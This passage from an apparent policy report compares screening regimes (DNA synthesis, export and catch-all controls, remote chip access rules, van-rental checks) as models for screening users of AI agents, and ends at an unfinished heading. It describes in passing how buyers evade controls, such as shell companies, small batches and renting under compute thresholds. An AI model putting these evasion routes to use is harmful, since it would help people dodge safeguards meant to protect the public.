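The prohibition applies only to federal funding, and the government concedes that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. The prohibition also excludes "purely computational" research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. The policy does cover proposals to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials have promised an interagency group to monitor AI in biology but have not banned its use in hazardous projects.

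Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports infectious disease experts' objection that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for outbreaks. The Fink committee had a similar fear about a ban. Nobody knows how many attacks or accidents any of these policies has prevented, so the dispute rests on judgement. The new test is an improvement because it covers unlisted viruses, but two careful committees may now disagree about whether the same project is allowed.

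### A list for planning and tool use

Every entry on the biology lists pairs a biological material with a change to it, such as making a virus spread more easily. Planning and tool use are not tied to any comparable material. A useful entry for AI agents would have to name something that few honest users need, that a reviewer can recognise before the harm occurs, and that leaves a criminal with little more to do.

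| Possible entry | Can a reviewer recognise it in the request? | Which honest users need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a task of many steps | Yes | Nearly everyone |
| Running commands on a computer | Yes | Programmers, administrators |
| Scanning a network | Yes | Administrators |
| Entering a machine without its owner's consent | Only by checking the consent | None |
| Writing software that spreads itself between machines | Usually | A few security researchers |
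| Finding new weaknesses in widely used encryption | Usually | Cryptographers |

Planning, running commands and scanning are as routine for an agent as copying DNA is for a biology lab, so a list that included them would require review of most of an AI company's business.

Self-spreading software suits a list of dangerous work because it is a recognisable product, and its dangerous property resembles the transmissibility of a virus. But listing it does not restrict an agent's ability to plan. An agent that cannot write such software can still move through a company's machines one at a time. AI developers' safety policies already resemble specialised lists of this kind, with thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

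"Entering a machine without consent" is the closest description of what is wrong with a break-in but, as with the network inventory, the request doesn't show whether the owner agreed. Biology mostly avoids this problem because a contagious virus is just as contagious in a licensed laboratory. A list covering planning and tool use would therefore have to include the lack of permission from whoever the plan affects, and a reviewer would have to look outside the request to check for it.

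A list with a separate entry for each ability would also miss harmful plans made of ordinary steps, such as spear phishing. An entry for "deceiving a person into giving up a password" would cover the whole attack, but a reviewer would recognise the attack only if they could see the steps together and knew their purpose.

### Screening orders for DNA

The closest parallel in biology to screening an agent's users is screening DNA orders. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Each order specifies the exact sequence, so the supplier can compare it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before making anything. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA.

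Checking only the order or only the customer would work much worse than checking both. If suppliers refused every order that matched a dangerous virus, they would turn away vaccine developers, who may need part of that virus. If they relied only on the customer's identity, they would have to question every laboratory in depth about routine purchases. With both checks, suppliers can save the harder questions for customers whose orders match.

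An AI company can copy the customer check, and some have begun to. The order check is harder to copy because a DNA order describes the whole product, while a request for a network inventory describes only the first step of what the user intends. But the AI company can watch what happens after the request, whereas a DNA supplier can't see what happens to the material once it ships.

The legal basis for DNA screening in the United States is weak. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, through a 2023 revision to a condition of federal funding. Under that condition, described on ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make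 it, only from suppliers that follow the framework.

The May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff asked the White House about its status, noting that more than 400 days had passed since the order (Ossoff, 2026). In September 2026, the federal web page still described the replacement as forthcoming, leaving suppliers and laboratories without a new framework more than a year after the order.

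Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill, one of several before Congress, that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of such laws, the bill would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and would introduce audits and adversarial tests, in which examiners look for mistakes by suppliers that a criminal could exploit.

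There is little evidence on how much of the market is covered. Legis1, a site that follows legislation, reported in July 2026 that the 2024 framework applies only to federally funded work and that an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has partly filled the gap with a common protocol. The consortium's members are often said to hold about 80% of world capacity, but that figure is the consortium's own estimate and is years old. It also reflects only suppliers' promises to screen.

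Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that letting gene synthesis suppliers vouch for their own compliance left dangerous gaps, and calls for outside assessors to test how screening performs in practice. This is an advocacy group's judgement rather than a measurement, but the lack of a good measurement after sixteen years of guidance supports its case for testing. AI companies that grade their own safeguards are open to the same criticism.

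### The dispute over cryptography in December 2026

Cryptography is even harder to divide into safe and dangerous work than virology. Cryptographers learn whether a cipher is safe by trying to break it, so the same research produces attacks and justifies trust in the ciphers that survive. Governments have restricted the export of encryption products for decades, but AI has now raised the question of whether to restrict cryptographic discoveries too.

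In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards. Eight large technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

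Whether the agency also tried to slow the research is disputed. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a *New York Times* story, based on unnamed sources, that the agency had asked both companies to stop the work and to confine anything further to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He also reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. The agency disputed these reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

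Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing discovery (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts caution about publishing a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that confidence in a cipher comes from its surviving serious attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

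Her prediction that others would find the same things has some support, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. Early discovery is also unusually valuable here because people can replace a cipher, whereas they could not replace human immune systems in response to the H5N1 papers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, after previously expecting the move to take several years.

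The argument is less convincing about theft. Nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist, so a pause gives some protection that secrecy after the discovery can't. The amount of protection depends on how far ahead the American companies are. If rivals are several years behind, a short pause does defenders little harm, but if they are only months behind, the pause mostly delays the warning. Outsiders can't estimate that lead well, partly because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

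The companies have done roughly what the biosecurity board first recommended for the bird flu papers, announcing the conclusion and withholding the method. They have also restricted internal access to the findings, and they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That restriction could work as a list entry because it names a product and a target, and because few customers need such help. Those few include the academic cryptographers whose work Goldwasser wants to protect, so the companies will need a way to recognise them.

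## Export controls and the screening of buyers and purposes

Exporters have had to recognise suspicious customers for decades, because the law makes them partly responsible for who receives their goods and what the recipients do with them. Export law started with lists of controlled goods, and officials began considering buyers and purposes only after weapons programmes had used equipment that was not on any list.

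### Control by list

A list control describes an item, usually by its measurable technical properties, and requires the seller to obtain a licence before exporting it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress allowed the president to control exports of military equipment. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate which exports they withheld from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Today the State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods.

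Control lists are easy to apply because an exporter compares a data sheet with an entry and doesn't have to guess what the customer intends. But a list can separate harmful buyers from innocent ones only if the two groups need different amounts of whatever it measures. Governments have looked for such a measure for satellite navigation, encryption and hacking tools, with very different results.

The same satellite navigation chip can work out the position of a hiker or a missile. But a ballistic missile travels far faster and higher than nearly anything a civilian owns, so American rules long restricted receivers that could navigate above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or more. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, sets a limit of 600 metres a second for airborne receivers. An airliner cruises at roughly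 250 metres a second, 11 kilometres up. Manufacturers program ordinary receivers to stop reporting a position beyond the limits, and almost no customer notices. Those who do are mainly hobbyists who fly weather balloons, because some manufacturers apply the altitude limit regardless of speed.

A list can hardly work better than this, but it still covers only one kind of weapon. A receiver that obeys the limits can guide most cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as an airliner, and propeller drones, which fly much slower.

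Export controls worked less well for encryption. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and the restrictions depended mainly on the length of the key, the secret value that unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, but could seldom get it for anything stronger. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to find one such 40-bit key in about eight days. A 128-bit key would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> times as much work.

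Key length is easy to measure, but it shows only how hard an encrypted message is to read. A bank, a dissident and a drug trafficker all want a key that nobody can guess, so no limit on key length can stop the trafficker without also stopping the bank. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and in January 2000 the government began to let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their key length, after a technical review. The old limit kept harming honest users long afterwards, because many web servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force a connection to use these keys and read the traffic.

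The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their export lists, tried to control hacking tools by describing a technique. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The entry defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also either takes data or diverts a running program to carry out instructions from outside. The entry controlled the tools for producing, delivering and communicating with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

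Security researchers objected that this described their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that diverts another program in this way, then sends the details to the manufacturer, which may well be abroad. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received nearly 300 comments, many warning that researchers might need a licence to report a flaw. BIS dropped the proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on tools to those for generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software.

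The American rules, which took effect in 2022, allow many sales of these tools without a licence, with exceptions for certain countries and government buyers. A seller does need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. The rule depends on permission because nobody had found a technical property that separates an intruder's tool from a tester's. Any check on network inventories would have to depend on permission too.

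### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control covers goods that are not on any control list. It requires a licence when the seller knows, or the government has told the seller, that the goods are going to a forbidden end user or end use. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official, traces the American version to the early 1980s, when it applied only to nuclear work. Before and during the Gulf War, officials discovered that Iraq had been using low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

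Listing every such item would have meant licensing much of the country's trade. Over 95% of American exports were on no list in 2000. The government had shortened its lists as the Cold War ended, and the number of licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. It responded to Iraq with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which began in 1990 and extended the nuclear catch-all to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The principle, as Nilsson describes it, is to control who receives an item and what they do with it, whatever the item can do. A developer faces the same choice with a benign capability, because restricting the capability would also restrict much legitimate use.

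The control depends heavily on what counts as knowing. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts. In Nilsson's shorter version, reason to believe is enough. A company therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask. But under BIS guidance, a seller that sees no warning signs has no general duty to investigate and may accept what the customer tells it.

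Warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, are mostly mismatches, such as Nilsson's example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. A customer may also refuse to explain what a product is for, offer cash for something that buyers normally finance, decline the usual installation and training, or name a freight company as the final destination. A red flag obliges the seller to find an explanation before shipping, but it does not prove wrongdoing.

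Exporters complained early on that they did not know which foreign companies worried the government. In response, officials set up a process for telling them, either by letter to an individual exporter or by public notice. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes the main public lists that now serve this purpose.

The Entity List is the best known. A committee drawn from several departments can add a company if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Anyone who then wants to sell to the company must apply for the licences its entry specifies, sometimes for goods that other buyers can receive without one.

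The Unverified List names companies that BIS could not check, perhaps because inspectors couldn't find them or their government refused to cooperate. Before selling to one, an exporter must get a signed statement of the end use, end user and destination. If BIS remains unable to check a company for long, it may move the company to the Entity List. A separate list of military buyers had 57 Chinese entries when Tongele and colleagues wrote their slides. They warn that the list isn't exhaustive and that exporters must still look into customers who are not on it.

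A listed company can evade screening by name if it registers a new company, which costs little. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed companies, but it then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Even when in force, an ownership rule doesn't cover a trader who buys on a listed company's behalf but has no formal tie to it.

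### One sale of an ordinary chip

Suppose a distributor in Texas receives an order from a trading company in Istanbul for 20,000 washing-machine controller chips at $2 each. The chip is too simple to be on the Commerce Department's list. The distributor would work through the rules roughly as follows.

1. It looks up the destination. This chip needs no licence for Turkey, but it would need one for Russia.
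2. It compares the trading company, the freight company and any end user it knows of with the government's lists, and finds no match.
3. It checks whether BIS has written to it about this buyer or this kind of sale. BIS hasn't.
4. It looks for warning signs and finds three. The trading company registered in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its website advertises furniture, and it wants the chips delivered to a freight company's warehouse.
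5. It asks who will use the chips. The trader names a washing-machine factory near Ankara, and the distributor telephones the factory.
6. If the factory confirms the order, the distributor can ship. If the factory has never heard of the trader, the distributor has reason to suspect a forbidden destination, and must either refuse the order or apply for a licence.

If it applies, Commerce normally consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The factors Nilsson lists include whether the item suits the stated use, the risk that somebody will divert it, and the track records of the buyer and seller.

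The telephone call is the most useful step because the trader doesn't control the factory. But the distributor makes the call only because the trader was careless. If the trader had set up a plausible electronics website and had a few years of accounts, it would have raised no flags, and the distributor could lawfully have shipped that afternoon.

The size of an order also affects how carefully a seller will screen it. An hour of checking is reasonable for a $40,000 sale, but no distributor will spend that long on a $40 sale. Buyers for Russia take advantage of this by purchasing in small batches, according to an opinion article from CEPA, a Washington policy institute. The article suggests extra checks when dozens of small orders for the same chip go to one address in a suspicious trading hub. Sellers would have to pool their records to do this, because each may see only one of the orders.

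### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put this system under far more strain than Iraq had. BIS's *Common High Priority List* (2024), which the bureau developed with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, lists 50 kinds of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, each by its six-digit customs code. Four codes for integrated circuits form the top tier, because Russia makes few of them and few other countries produce them. Lower tiers include digital cameras, ball bearings, lathes and multimeters. The codes cover many products too simple for the Commerce Department's ordinary list.

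Customs codes exist for collecting duties and statistics. A single code, 8542.31, covers processors and controllers for everything from dishwashers to data centres, so it can't distinguish a weapons part from an appliance part. The controls on Russia therefore went by destination, and the countries that imposed them stopped supplying Russia's appliance makers along with its missile makers. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia had been buying an almost negligible share of these countries' exports of the goods, so the ban cost them little. A similar ban on sales to China or Turkey would cost far more.

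Investigators in Ukraine have repeatedly found Western chips in the wreckage of Russian weapons. The CEPA article reports 31 foreign components in a single Kh-101 cruise missile. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) describes the parts of the Orlan-10, a drone that locates Ukrainian troops and vehicles for quick strikes. A Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems runs the drone's generator, and its flight controller uses chips from a company whose products often go into washing machines and weather stations. Military-grade chips tolerate heat better, but Russian factories compensate by fitting heat sinks and thick insulation around ordinary ones. The drone also carries parts from U-blox, a Swiss maker of satellite navigation receivers, and it flies far too slowly for the old speed limit on receivers to affect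 it.

Feldstein and Brauer call such components "omni-use" because they are used in every part of the economy. They are a physical version of a benign capability, since they have no weapons-specific part that their makers could leave out.

### Imports before and after 2022

Before the war, Russia bought much of this equipment from Europe. According to the tracker by Risinger and colleagues, published by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, the Netherlands sold Russia about $20 million of top-tier chips a month in 2021. The figure jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. After the invasion, direct sales from the countries behind the controls almost stopped. Russia's total imports of the 50 kinds of goods fell to well under half their earlier level, then recovered somewhat in late 2022 as Chinese sales grew. Over the longer period, their value has been down by more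 than half, and China now supplies about 75% of these imports.

The effect varied by product. Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of top-tier chips, but its reported sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch ones. Russia has had much less trouble getting bearings and optical parts, for which it turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Risinger and colleagues think imports of these parts probably fell very little.

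Other researchers are more pessimistic. Feldstein and Brauer wrote in March 2024 that Russia's supplies of transistors and microprocessors had fallen steeply in 2022 but were back at pre-war levels. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined more than 295,000 shipment records for *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* and found over $1.5 billion of top-tier chips going from China to Russia between May 2022 and December 2023. That is about $75 million a month, more than the Netherlands sold at its December 2021 peak.

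Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Russia no longer publishes its customs statistics, so Risinger and colleagues add up what other countries report selling to it, and acknowledge that the total is an undercount. The undercount has probably grown since 2022, because Russia has moved from suppliers that report their trade fully to suppliers with a reason to hide it. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these imports in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. The value of these imports has therefore probably fallen less than measured.

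On the other hand, if Russia now pays more for each chip, the number of chips has fallen further than their total dollar value. Risinger and colleagues believe prices have risen, but they have left measuring them to later editions of the tracker. Until someone does, nobody can say with much confidence how many fewer chips Russia gets.

### Named buyers and nervous banks

The shipment records are better evidence about how well lists of names work. The United States or Ukraine eventually sanctioned 15 of the 50 largest Russian importers, six of them only after the records end. Of the nine whose later behaviour the institute could observe, two stopped buying from Chinese firms, while the other seven continued and together imported over $35 million more. The sanctioned companies accounted for only about 15% of the total trade, so even perfect enforcement against them would not have stopped most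 of it.

These figures show how well listing buyers by name works when the seller is in a country that doesn't enforce the list. They don't show that a distributor in Texas would have ignored the same names. But resale moves the sale to the listed buyer to wherever sellers care least about the list, and the original manufacturer has no part in that sale.

Pressure on the intermediaries sometimes worked much faster. India's monthly sales to Russia of goods such as electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July 2024 a senior American Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association, hinting at consequences for banks that financed such trade. By September monthly sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues see the fall as a sign of how effective the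 threat of American sanctions on foreign banks can be, though they acknowledge that Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade.

A bank has more to lose than a trading company with a rented office, because it can't easily close and reopen under another name and it depends on access to dollars. So a check at the bank may achieve more than a check at the buyer, even though the bank knows less about the goods.

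### Whether higher prices and delays count as success

People who agree about the trade figures can still disagree about whether the controls worked, because they judge them against different aims. President Biden promised to impair Russia's ability to compete in a high-tech economy, and officials hoped to degrade its military. By that standard, Feldstein and Brauer judge the controls a failure, noting that Russia's arms factories have greatly increased production. According to the CEPA article, some leakage is inevitable, and governments need only raise its cost and cut its volume. Risinger and colleagues take a position in between, finding the reduction in imports considerable, given that Russia needed more of these goods in wartime, but accepting that Russia still obtains Western products on a large scale.

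Higher prices alone do little to slow weapons production. Suppose, with invented figures, that chips make up 5% of the cost of a missile. If smugglers triple the price of the chips, the missile costs 10% more, and a government at war will pay. A shortage does more damage, since a factory that gets half the chips it needs and can't find substitutes will finish half the missiles. Delay does less damage than a shortage but more than a price increase. It hurts most when the buyer has no stockpile or keeps changing its designs, and Russia seems to have built a stockpile before the invasion.

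On this evidence, the controls clearly failed to deny Russia ordinary chips but probably reduced its supply of better ones. Reducing supply is worthwhile against an army, which needs millions of parts and has to keep finding willing sellers. It is much less useful against an intruder who wants a single network inventory and can put up with a high price and a week's delay. A screening system for agents therefore can't rely as much on delay and expense to prevent misuse.

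### Renting chips from abroad

For years, American export law did not cover cloud services, because a customer who rents computing power receives no goods. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When the United States later restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

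ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed broke export controls. Nvidia, which makes the chips, put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025.

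According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip under January 2026 rules must describe how the recipient will check its own customers to prevent forbidden users from gaining remote access. The exporter must also list intended remote users in certain countries, including China. These conditions extend the seller's duty to its customer's customers, but they apply only to exporters who need a licence.

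A broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS presented it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers' ownership. The rule separately requires licences for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned recipients.

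Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 units. The threshold equals about 760 of these chips, far fewer than a leading AI company uses to train a new model.

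The licence legally covers the chips, but in practice the rule controls the service, because it also applies when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has. An operator that bought chips for European customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case.

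A data centre operator can see who is logged in every day and can cut them off, whereas the distributor in Texas cannot track its washing-machine chips after they ship. BIS can therefore ask for checks that continue after the sale.

The rule still doesn't measure harm. A supplier needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese hospital group studying X-rays, but may not need one, at least under this provision, to rent 500 to a military laboratory. The threshold also applies to the capacity of a single data centre, or of linked ones that operate as a unit, so a customer could apparently stay under it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one very large model, which needs its chips close together, but well for running thousands of separate agents.

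The licence requirement depends partly on purpose. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown, because BIS considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, so an operator that relies on the exemption will have to trust the customer's description or find some way to check what the chips are being used for.

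For companies that sell access to agents, an older BIS interpretation may matter more than the November rule. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use commercial software on an American server is not an export, provided that they can't download the software or obtain its code or controlled technology. Wiley's lawyers think the November rule narrows the related exemption for computing power without overturning it. On that reading, letting a customer abroad instruct an agent on an American server is generally not an export either, although sanctions and the restrictions on helping weapons programmes still apply. The November rule also removed a list entry for the trained weights of AI models, which dated from January 2025 and had never been enforced.

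## Vehicles used as weapons and the screening of renters

A clerk at a van rental desk has much the same problem as the chip distributor in Texas, but less time to solve it, because the customer expects to drive away within the hour. Rental companies and governments have tried harder to identify dangerous customers since 2016, when a man killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice.

### Vehicle attacks since 2013

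*Update on Vehicle Rammings*, by Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) of the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University, gives what is probably the fullest public count of such attacks. It counts attacks that terrorise the general public, whether planned or impulsive. It generally leaves out attacks on people the driver knew and on officials or soldiers, as well as attacks on other vehicles, which are usually road rage.

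They also leave out incidents in which people drove cars into Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020, which they had studied separately. They judged 19 of 52 such incidents clearly malicious, 16 possibly malicious and nine accidental. So even after the event, researchers often couldn't tell what a driver had intended.

Researchers recorded 270 attacks worldwide from 2013 to mid-2025, which killed 480 people and injured 2,757. The United States had the most attacks, 85, which killed 56 people, while 20 attacks in China killed 163. The richer countries that the researchers consider most relevant to the United States had 156 attacks and 251 deaths. The attack in Nice caused a third of those deaths, and the researchers warn that adding or removing one very deadly attack can change their trend lines dramatically. Attacks on public gatherings and pedestrianised streets made up 29% of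 the 156 but caused 77% of the deaths, which is a strong argument for barriers.

Jenkins and Butterworth think that one attack inspires another. Drivers hit crowds in the German cities of Magdeburg, Munich and Mannheim within eleven weeks in the winter of 2024–25. But randomly timed events also cluster, and Jenkins and Butterworth report no test that would rule out chance. If the effect is real, a rental company would gain most from asking extra questions in the weeks after a widely reported attack.

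A list of terrorism suspects would cover only some of these drivers. In the richer countries since 1964, 77% of attackers either had no known motive or appeared to be mentally disturbed. They caused 37% of the deaths, so the ideological minority was far deadlier per attack. But a terrorism list at the time is unlikely to have included the man who drove a rented van through Toronto in 2018, killing at least 10 people. He belonged to the "incel" movement of men who resent women for rejecting them.

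Attackers kill more people when they use rented or stolen vehicles, particularly large ones. According to Axios' *What to know about Turo*, an earlier Mineta analysis of 184 attacks up to 2018 found that the 5% involving rented cars caused 29% of the deaths. Those attacks killed nearly eight times as many people on average as the others, but there were only about nine of them, presumably including Nice.

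The same analysis found that attackers who rent have usually planned the attack and very often choose a larger vehicle. The planning and the larger vehicles probably explain most of the extra deaths. If a rental company refuses them, such attackers can use their own car or steal a lorry, as the man who attacked a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 did. Even a flawless check on renters would have affected only one attack in 20 and prevented at most 29% of the deaths, minus those the same attackers would have caused by other means.

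On 14 July 2016, a man inspired by Islamic State drove a large rented lorry into a crowd gathered for Bastille Day fireworks in Nice. He drove at about 55 miles an hour (90 km/h) where people could not easily get out of the way, killing 86 people and injuring more than 400. On 1 January 2025, an American-born army veteran who claimed allegiance to the same group drove a rented pickup truck into New Year crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. He killed 14 people and injured 57 before police shot him dead. It was the deadliest attack of its kind in the United States.

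### Britain's voluntary scheme

The British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association counts three attacks with rental vehicles in London between March and June 2017, which together killed 14 people. In the worst, on 3 June, three men killed eight people by driving a hired van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbing people around Borough Market. Auto Express' *UK van hire rules could be tightened after terror attacks* reports that the men had wanted a 7.5-tonne lorry but couldn't get one because their payment failed.

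The failed payment is the best evidence from Britain that a check at the rental desk can reduce harm, since a heavier vehicle would probably have killed more people on the bridge. Nobody designed that check to stop terrorists, and the public knows about it only because the men went on to attack in a smaller vehicle. If the refusal had made them give up, the company's records would show just another failed payment. Attacks that screening prevents leave very little trace, so counting the attacks that got through can't show how well screening works.

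The Department for Transport launched the voluntary Rental Vehicle Security Scheme on 6 December 2018, although the industry had asked for a mandatory one, according to BVRLA's *Inquest Arising from the deaths in the Westminster terror attack* (2019). The BVRLA had also offered to share rental records in bulk, with legal safeguards, so that the authorities could compare them with their own lists. Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, promised in *Response to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) Report* (2019) that the department would review the scheme within 12 to 18 months of its launch and consider making some or all of it compulsory.

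The Department for Transport sets out the current rules in *The Rental Vehicle Security Scheme code of practice* (2026). Companies that follow them accept only electronic payment, compare the photograph on the licence with the customer, and train staff to report suspicious behaviour. Staff should ask anyone hiring a van what it is for. Before hiring out a large commercial vehicle, they should also look the customer up in the official register of licensed lorry and bus operators.

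Checking the register is the strongest of these measures because, like the chip distributor's call to the factory, it doesn't rely on the customer's word. But someone who hires a van to move house needs no operator's licence, so staff can only ask questions and judge the answers. Electronic payment mainly helps police trace a renter afterwards, which may deter a thief but matters less to an attacker who expects to die or go to prison.

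### The coroner's proposal

After the inquests into the London Bridge deaths, the Chief Coroner's *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2019) asked the government to consider requiring rental companies to report every hire in real time, so that a computer could compare it with lists of "subjects of interest", people whom the security services have investigated. Ministers had already considered checks against watch lists after an attack in Barcelona in August 2017, according to PoliticsHome's *Government reviewing car hire rules after Barcelona attack*.

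A witness from the rental company Hertz told the inquests that the company could and would report all its hires, though he accepted that the system could be difficult to set up and run. The coroner acknowledged that the government would have to weigh the cost against realistic benefits, and that terrorists have other ways to get large vehicles.

Such a check might have caught one of the London attackers and missed another. Khuram Butt, one of the three men at London Bridge, was under investigation by MI5, the domestic security service, so a van hired in his name would have produced a match. MI5 had resumed work on him a month before the attack, after a six-week suspension. Khalid Masood, who drove a hired car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge that March, would not have matched a list of current suspects, because MI5 had closed his case in December 2010. Adding closed cases would lengthen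 the list, and more of the matches would probably be innocent people.

After a match, a police officer would also still have to make the hardest decision, whether to stop the suspect. Most suspects who hire a van presumably have something to move, and Butt's hire alone would not have shown what he planned. The officer might have had only hours to decide.

In *Inquests arising from the deaths in the London Bridge and Borough Market* (2019), the BVRLA said its members were prepared to share data. But they handled a large share of a market with about 16.2 million car and van rentals a year, or about 44,000 a day, and the association did not want to overwhelm the security services or place a disproportionate burden on rental firms. A computer can easily check that many names against a list, and banks check far more payments against sanctions lists. The greater burden would fall on the officers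 who investigate each match, since even a small rate of false matches would create a lot of work.

The association made the voluntary scheme a condition of membership and began checking compliance in its audits in January 2020. This did not bind companies outside the association. When the coroner wrote, companies in the scheme handled 80% of British rentals, but many small firms had not joined. An attacker can choose where to rent, so checks that cover 80% of rentals may stop far fewer than 80% of attackers.

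In April 2026, more than six years after the coroner's proposals, the published code was still voluntary and contained no real-time check against lists of suspects. It asks companies to share records with the police when the law allows. Britain has therefore produced no public evidence on whether real-time checks would work.

### Turo's risk score

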